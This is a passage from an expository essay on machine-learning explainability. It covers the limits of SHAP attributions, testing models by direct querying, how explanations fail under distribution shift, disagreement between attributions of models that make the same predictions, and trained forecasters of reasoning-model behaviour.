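The theorem limits what one attribution can reveal about one neighbourhood, but it does not show that a collection of attributions is uninformative about a class. A second attribution, at $x = 1$, would distinguish the two models in the earlier example, because it is 1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, plotting a feature's SHAP values against its values for many inputs shows that feature's function, up to a constant.

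The sign of a feature's average attribution over a class may not show the direction of the feature's effect. If the feature lies between −1 and 1 for every member of the class and the baseline is 3, changing the model only where the feature exceeds 1 can give the average any value. Collections of attributions can also mislead when features interact, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed with data on a ring.

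The theorem does not apply to averaged gradients, because they are not complete attributions, but they justify predictions only about small changes, and only on average over the class. The theorem also does not apply to questions about how to divide a total, such as the gap between two applicants' scores, because those questions are not about the effect of a small change.

### Running the model instead

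For someone who does want to know how the output responds to a change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model. They work out the cost for spurious features. Suppose the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of width $\delta$. An output that changes by $\varepsilon$ at one point must also differ from the original for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. A random test value therefore has a chance of $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of revealing the change, and $n$ test values reveal it with probability

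$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, each run has a 40% chance of success. Five runs detect the change 92% of the time and never produce a false positive.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially if the user has to vary several features together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the chance per run falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500, and 90% reliability takes about 22,000 runs (Bilodeau and colleagues say roughly 20,000). For 20 pixels it takes about 210 million. These figures assume that the largest change is not at the edge of the range. If it occurs only in one corner, the chance halves for every pixel, and ten pixels could need about 22 million runs. Real networks may respond more smoothly than this worst case, and a user who knows what the watermark looks like can remove it, which takes one run per image.

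Direct querying extends easily to whole classes, and partial dependence and ICE plots already do this for tabular data. With photographs, the right change is difficult to make, as Canizales and colleagues found when they edited the sea out of pictures of ships. How informative a query is also depends on the user's guess about what to change. A user who doesn't suspect the copyright tag on the horse photographs won't remove it, so heat maps and clustering remain useful for deciding what to test.

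### When the inputs change

An explanation can make good predictions for one set of inputs and fail on another. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, treats an explanation as a simple model that stands in for the original. Suppose the two are almost equally accurate on the original inputs, with average errors that differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose also that there is a region where the explanation's average error is at least $\delta$ higher. If new inputs replace a share $\lambda$ of the old ones and all come from that region, the explanation's extra error is at least

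$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

For example, a lender might explain its model with the rule "applicants with a steady income get a loan". The rule matches the model's decision for everyone except self-employed applicants, for whom it is wrong 60% of the time. They make up 2% of applicants, so the rule's overall error is 1.2%. If self-employed people then replace a tenth of the applicants, their share rises to about 12% and the rule's error to about 7%, although the model hasn't changed.

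The result requires a region of inputs where the explanation is often wrong. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would not fail, and one whose errors were small and evenly spread could not get much worse. The proof simply moves inputs into the region where the explanation is wrong, but it shows why a high average accuracy is not enough to decide how far to trust an explanation. A user also needs to know which distribution of interest the average was taken over and where the errors are concentrated. Li recommends combining many explanations instead of relying on one. That could reduce the errors, but the same argument applies if the combination is still wrong in some region.

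### Same labels, different attributions

Replacing a model with another that makes the same predictions can change the explanation. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets. Four combine decision trees, and the fifth, logistic regression, is based on a weighted sum. The study kept only the test cases to which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of the total, and compared how each pair of models ranked the features by SHAP value. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

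The average correlation was 0.68 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.42 for pairs of one tree-based and one linear model. In the COMPAS data, a tree-based model and a linear model both rated some of the same defendants as high-risk, but for these defendants the tree-based model gave the most weight to prior convictions and the linear model to age. A defendant could therefore receive the same rating for a different stated reason if the court used another model.

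This does not prove that any of the explanations are wrong. Suppose one lender's model approves only applicants with an income, and another's approves only homeowners. The models agree on applicants who have both or neither, but their correct explanations name different features, and they would disagree about an applicant who had only an income. The models in the study likewise gave the same labels to the cases compared, but may respond differently to other inputs. An auditor who has checked one model's explanations therefore can't assume that they hold for its replacement.

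Thackshanaramana B argues that the kind of model is the main cause of disagreement, but the results for neural networks fit this less well. Pairs of networks with the same design disagreed substantially in 34.4% of comparisons, against 10.0% for pairs of tree-based models and 6.7% for pairs of linear ones. Thackshanaramana B suggests that random differences in training are responsible and calls the result a limitation. In a controlled test, tree-based models trained with different random seeds had identical rankings. This is weak support, because the seed probably has no effect on that type of model with default settings, so the test may have compared identical models.

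In a milder example from Li, the average SHAP values of four features differed somewhat across five accurate models of a simulated credit score. Only the two least important features changed rank order, and their true values were almost equal, at 24 and 25. How much such disagreement matters depends on whether it changes what the reader would do.

### Forecasting without an explanation

If the aim is prediction, one can train a model to make the predictions directly. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) applies this approach to reasoning models, which write a long text of intermediate steps before they answer. The forecaster receives a prompt, the reasoning from a single run and the answer. In one task, it predicts how likely the reasoning model is to give the same answer again. In the other, it predicts how much removing each part of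 the prompt, such as one sentence of evidence, would reduce the chance of that answer.

The training labels came from direct querying. If the model gives an answer in a share $c$ of its runs on the full prompt, and in a share $c_{-s}$ without part $s$, the effect of removing that part is

$$\frac{c - c_{-s}}{c}$$

with negative values counted as zero. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives 0.67. Levy and colleagues ran each version of a prompt ten times. The test prompts had an average of 58 removable parts with usable labels, so a typical set of labels took almost 600 runs. The forecaster itself started as a copy of the model under study and needs only one pass over the text, which makes it cheap to use once it exists.

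They compared it with two much stronger language models that read the same material without training on the task. The table shows rank correlations with the measured behaviour of OLMo-3-7B-Think on a mix of word problems, fact checking and logic puzzles.

| Predictor | Effect of removing a part | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.731 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.308 |
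| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.305 |

The forecaster had a large lead overall in predicting repeated answers, although Claude did slightly better on the fact-checking questions. The forecaster's lead in predicting the effect of removals was small but statistically significant. It led clearly on both tasks for a second, smaller reasoning model, Qwen3.5-2B.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. The evidence supports this for repeated answers, where the forecaster's correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316 without the reasoning text. For removals it fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the reasoning text added little to the prompt and the answer. Levy and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss as substantial on both tasks.

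The forecaster also generalised only partly to new datasets. When trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, it reached correlations of 0.37 to 0.65 for removals, but only 0.01 to 0.24 for repeated answers. Further training on the third dataset improved all these figures, but that requires more runs of the reasoning model to produce new labels.

### Whether a forecast answers the question

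Explanation and prediction can each occur without the other, although many people, including philosophers and computer scientists cited by Levy and colleagues, see explanation as a device for prediction. A falling barometer can be used to predict a storm but doesn't explain it. Syphilis was a poor basis for predicting Smith's paresis, even though it explained the condition.

Some questions about behaviour are only about what would happen, so an accurate forecast is enough to answer them. For example, a company could forecast how often its model would change its answer if users left out a certain kind of evidence, then average the results over thousands of prompts or compare two groups of users. It would still have to decide which parts of different prompts count as the same kind of evidence, because the third sentence can mean something different in each prompt, just as a given pixel can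 show something different in each photograph.

A forecast is less useful for finding what a set of errors has in common. It can identify the trucks that a network will probably label "car", but it returns a number for each truck, and the developer still has to work out what the trucks share. The forecaster is also a neural network with billions of weights, so inspecting it is no easier than inspecting the original network.

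An explanation can also suggest new tests, such as the one in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's Texas features with California ones. A forecaster that had only seen the effects of removing sentences would have no basis for predicting the result. But a company that only wants to send unreliable answers to a human reviewer does not need such an explanation. It needs forecasts that stay accurate on its own users' prompts, and it can check the forecasts by rerunning the model on a sample of them.
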